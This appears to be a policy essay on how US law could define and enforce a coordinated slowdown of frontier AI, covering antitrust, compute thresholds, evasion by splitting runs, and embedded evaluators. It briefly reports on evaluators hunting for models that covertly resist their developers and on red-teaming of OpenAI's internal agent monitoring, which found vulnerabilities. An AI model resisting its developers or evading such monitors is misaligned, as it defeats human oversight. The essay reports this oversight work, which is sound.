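US antitrust law makes it hard for the leaders to draw a line among themselves, even if a slowdown works best when everyone near the front joins. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and bare agreements among competitors to restrict output, as illegal "per se", without asking whether they had good effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

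A court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, according to Holland & Knight. If it treated the agreement as illegal per se, a safety justification would probably not save it. The law firm thinks a promise to slow down together looks much worse than a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. By that reasoning, an agreed frontier line would resemble the worse kind of promise, because the leaders would be deciding together who must improve more slowly and by how much.

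Existing exemptions protect such agreements only in part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and it exempts ventures that notify the government from the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally win. The Act was written for companies that do research together, so it fits a shared safety laboratory much better than a promise to do less research.

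Amodei has therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sees no need for one and says his company has already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The Indian Express reports that some antitrust experts agree that current law allows competitors to cooperate on preventing catastrophes. They may be right about conversations, but a binding limit on how fast each company improves its models is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids, and a waiver that covered it would have to be broader than the one Amodei describes.

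Neither version has had much support in Washington. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt in September to pass an exemption. By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration called the request "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, answered "no, no, no" to the exemption and to letting companies write the rules (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). He would make companies pay for the harm their agents cause, which would leave each company to decide how fast to go.

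If Congress drew the line, it would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another. Companies can also slow down separately, as Anthropic has done, since Section 1 applies only to agreements. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms make no agreement, and each sets its speed by watching the other. But they find that, at intermediate levels of risk, this works only if new models become public quickly enough. A firm that can hide its progress for long can build a large lead before its rival responds. Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay by reporting each company's internal progress to a regulator, which would then publish it, without any contact between the rivals.

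## Keeping the line current and hard to evade

The first model passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, nearly doubling each year. A model that has crossed a fixed line stays above it, so the 200 would include many that the leaders had overtaken years earlier.

A slowdown rule with this trigger would end up holding back the followers it should leave alone.

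The drafters of President Biden's executive order meant the 10^26 threshold as a stopgap. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order required the Department of Commerce to write its own technical definition and keep updating it, with the threshold applying until then. The order is no longer in force, but three states have copied the threshold into law.

US export controls on supercomputers became outdated in a similar way. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by how many million operations a second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to keep revising it to avoid hurting American computer makers. Later the measure became obsolete too, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Whoever updates an AI line may need to replace the measure as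 well as the threshold.

### Who can move the line, and how fast

| Way of updating | Who decides | Evidence | Time needed | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure fixed in a statute | The legislature | No set standard | Until a new bill passes | New York dropped its cost floor and distillation clause; 10^26 stayed |
| California's annual reassessment | The Department of Technology recommends, the legislature decides | Technical developments, outside advice, federal and international standards | Up to a year until the next review, then a new bill | None; first review due by January 1, 2027 |
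| EU delegated act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Better algorithms and more efficient hardware | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | Still 10^25 in mid-2026 |
| Definition kept by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (proposed) | The Center, after consulting companies | Capabilities relevant to severe risks | Depends on the procedure Congress sets | Congress has not created it |

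New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it, so a statute can change quickly when politicians have already struck a deal. California's Department of Technology can report that the 10^26 threshold covers too many models, but legislators still have to pass a bill to change it.

The European Commission can change its compute threshold by itself through a delegated act, a regulation that the Parliament and the Council can block but not rewrite. Even so, the threshold was still 10^25 after the largest training runs had probably passed ten times that.

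Maldonado's proposal would give the job to people who already test models, but the Center may not have enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about a proposal to require testing by the Center before release. Developers could release a model if the Center missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind them only if the Center had enough staff and tools to finish on time. The institute also warns about vague terms. Four years after Congress told operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, the government still hasn't settled which incidents count.

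Companies release models much faster than any of these procedures run. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 48 days later, on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, Freedom Bunker reports. Not every release is a new generation, but even the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands more than once every four months.

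US agencies usually write rules through a procedure that takes 12 to 24 months, according to one reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's proposals. That is 8 to 15 times the interval between Anthropic's two releases. Suppose an agency proposes a line at the size of the leader's largest run, and runs keep growing fivefold a year. The line would be a fifth of the leader's size if it took effect after 12 months, and a twenty-fifth if it took effect after 24. If the agency could update the line every quarter, the line would never fall below about two-thirds of the leader's size.

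### What US law lets an agency decide

The slow part is notice and comment. An agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, answers them and publishes the final version, which usually takes effect 30 to 60 days later. If the rule is economically important, a White House office also reviews its costs and benefits, which typically adds several months.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes ways to shorten the rulemaking process. An agency can skip some or all of the steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress can also set a deadline in the statute or exempt updates from notice and comment.

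Courts are the other obstacle. Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. For example, one statute regulated "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy defined them as motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won in 2011 because its reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, so today a court would decide for itself which definition was better.

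If a statute regulated "frontier models" without explicitly authorising an agency to define them, the agency could face a lawsuit over its authority every time it moved the line. Congress can avoid this by giving a named agency the power to define the term, but deciding how much power to grant is harder. If the agency can change only the compute figure, it probably can't switch to another measure when compute stops being useful. If the grant is very broad, a company could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political significance. A company could also argue that Congress had given away its own lawmaking power. That argument has succeeded against statutes only twice, both times in 1935, though some commentators expect the Supreme Court to revive it.

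Putting a formula in the statute would avoid most of these problems. The threshold could be, for example, a tenth of the largest training run that any developer reported in the past year. The agency would then only collect the reports and calculate the threshold, much as the IRS adjusts tax brackets for inflation. A formula based on compute would still fail if compute stopped being a good measure, so the statute would also need a slower procedure for replacing the formula.

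Another approach is to borrow from chemical regulation. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known chemicals, and the law treats any chemical not on the list as new. A similar AI law would cover models whose abilities and risks regulators don't yet understand, and a model would leave the category once they did. This suits a rule that spares followers, because a developer that reproduces what the leaders could do a year ago is usually building something familiar. But an official would have to decide when a model is familiar enough, and two models with the same test scores can behave differently.

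All of this assumes Congress passes a statute. The AI Futures Project believes the government could order US companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. The same commenter replied that no existing law mentions training runs or compute allocation. The president's emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act come closest, but the Supreme Court has barred the president from using the emergency powers for peacetime tariffs, and Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more. The commenter expects a new law to take four to six years to become enforceable. Another reader objected that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

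### Ways around the line

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large transactions into smaller ones to avoid the report. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops on frontier regulation held in 2023, warn that strict rules tied to a compute figure would tempt AI developers to do much the same when accounting for their training compute. Splitting transactions to avoid the report is itself a crime under US law, and a slowdown law could also make it a crime to divide a training run or a company to stay below the line.

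Splitting a run can be hard to spot. Suppose one firm pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to an unrelated firm, which adds another 9 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Training has used 1.8 × 10^26 in total, but neither firm has used more than 10^26. The final version of California's SB 1047 covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. That clause would have missed the second firm, because the model it bought was below the line. A rule that adds up all the compute in a model's history, whoever paid for it, would catch the second firm.

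Counting affiliates, as California's law and the FRONTIER Act do, stops a company from hiding its spending in subsidiaries. But two independent companies could still divide one project by contract and stay under a $1 billion line by spending $900 million each. The rule could also combine the spending of firms that develop a model jointly.

A covered company can also get a partner to do work the rule forbids. Under the AI Futures Project's allocation rule, a leader with 100 units of compute may use 5 to improve its models. Suppose it sells 20 units to a partner, which uses the leader's models to solve programming problems, grades the answers and sells back the best ones. Now 25 units go toward the leader's next model, though its books list 20 of them as customer service. The group's ban on buying AI-generated data prevents the partner from selling the answers back, but the partner could post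 them on a public website instead. Drafters could extend the ban to free data from customers, and make companies record the origin of each training set so that auditors can trace it.

A rule that binds a US company wherever its chips are would stop it from escaping by moving its training abroad, but wouldn't bind a foreign developer that trains a model and licenses it to American customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes using access to chips to close that gap. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This threat is weaker against China, which makes its own chips. Toner and Fist add that heavy rules for large clusters of the best chips could push developers towards scattered or less advanced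 ones, which regulators would find much harder to monitor.

Developers could also use open weights to evade the rule. A rule that counts only a developer's own compute will probably miss a developer that downloads a strong model and improves it. Adding the downloaded model's compute to the developer's total would also cover a student who slightly retrains a very large open model. A minimum retraining cost, like SB 1047's $10 million, would exempt the student but still cover the serious developer.

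A leader could also evade a waiting period by publishing its own weights. Suppose it must wait 90 days before using a new model in its research. If it publishes the model on the first day, developers the rule doesn't cover can build on it during the wait, and the leader can adopt whatever they publish. Regulators could require notice and testing before a covered company publishes weights. They could also judge a company by the best model it uses, including models that others trained.

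### Checking plans and compute records

Each of these rules depends on someone learning a company's plans in advance. Toner and Fist discuss a registry of large models, which another research group had proposed. Developers would report planned and finished models, along with their training compute, the main facts about their data and design, test results and security practices. They would have to register a model to use or sell it legally, so honest developers would have a reason to file.

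The regulator could then compare the plan with records from the data centre. Suppose a developer registers a 30-day run on 100,000 H100 chips. At 35 percent utilisation, it will use about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the line. If the data centre's usage report shows that the same chips are still training that model on day 40, the run has reached about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the line. The regulator would know within days, in time to order the developer to stop.

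Toner and Fist would have cloud providers identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute and require them to state how they plan to use it. A company that owns its data centres has no outside provider to check its claims. The AI Futures Project would send auditors into such companies, and thinks auditors and government penalties are enough within one country. It also mentions software that could make cheating harder. Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a chip that can certify which program ran there, and zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about a computation without revealing its contents. A company would probably have to tamper with its own hardware to defeat them. The group doubts this would hold up between rival states, where it wants physical devices such as taps on data-centre networks.

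Written reports alone would be a weak check. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubts that a legislator could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one as its own policy.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) explains that the company uses them because it can't publish everything that bears on safety, such as information about compute and training. Instead, it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

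METR received the widest access of any evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists the restrictions on the assessors.

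| Evaluator and company | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months looking for models that covertly resist their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff they talk to and can request redactions |
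| METR at OpenAI | Tests for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week review of the company's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of that promise. The terms do include some protection, since OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless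 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

None of these projects is responsible for deciding whether a company is above a line or for checking where its compute goes. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic comes closest, because a regulator could use its estimate to set the speed of a rule. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. If evaluators are to enforce a slowdown rule, the regulator will need access to information withheld from the public.

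Evaluators also need time. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on three weeks they had spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR says they found several new vulnerabilities. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

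Companies gave this access voluntarily, so they can withdraw it. Two readers of the AI Futures Project's post made this objection, and one pointed out that bank examiners have a legal right of entry and can arrive unannounced. Amodei's legislative principles would make embedded evaluators compulsory. For a slowdown rule, the law would also have to guarantee evaluators access to compute records and private interviews with staff, because a company has the most reason to restrict evaluators when they are about to find that it has crossed the line.

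### Keeping officials from abusing the line

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, Freedom Bunker reports. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. Anthropic has reason to take the complaint seriously, since the Pentagon blacklisted the company in March.

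An official might misuse discretion such as the power to lengthen Amodei's waiting period for much stronger models. If an agency added 60 days for one company and none for its rivals, it could wipe out much of that company's lead. The agency would only have to say that the company's model was a bigger advance than the others.

The AI Futures Project thinks a compute rule leaves less room for such abuse, because a company either used the compute for research or did not. But a fixed compute line gradually covers more followers as it becomes outdated. This suits the leaders, who would have little reason to ask Congress to update it.

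Court review best protects a company the agency dislikes when coverage depends on a published method. After Loper Bright, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so the agency can't stretch the word "frontier" to reach that company. But judges are less able to tell whether a model deserved a score of 183 or 186. If the agency must publish its formula and give the company its own results, the company can show a court where the agency departed from the method.

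Lawsuits also help leaders who want to delay. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post notes that a single district judge can freeze a rule while a case runs. If a rule holds the leaders to half speed and a judge freezes it for a year, they gain six extra months of progress. A statute could keep the reporting duties and the evaluators in place during the case and give the court a deadline for deciding the rest.

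Congress could also limit how far the agency may move the line. The statute might set the line at a tenth of the largest training run of the past year and let the agency raise or lower it by up to a factor of three after 30 days of public comment. Any change would apply to every developer at once. An official with a grudge could then change how many companies the rule covers, but would find it hard to target one. Emergency orders against a particular company could expire unless the agency makes a new finding, as the FRONTIER Act's orders do.

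The choice of evaluators needs similar protection. Under Anthropic's June framework, as The Decoder describes it, a system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. The framework also includes penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers. A hostile government could still send its harshest evaluator to a company it dislikes, but random assignment from an approved list would make that harder.

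State laws offer a check on federal favouritism. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. If a federal agency quietly exempted a company it liked, that company would still have to obey California's or New York's rules. But developers would face several definitions of the frontier at once, and Maldonado expects those definitions to diverge further unless Congress steps in.
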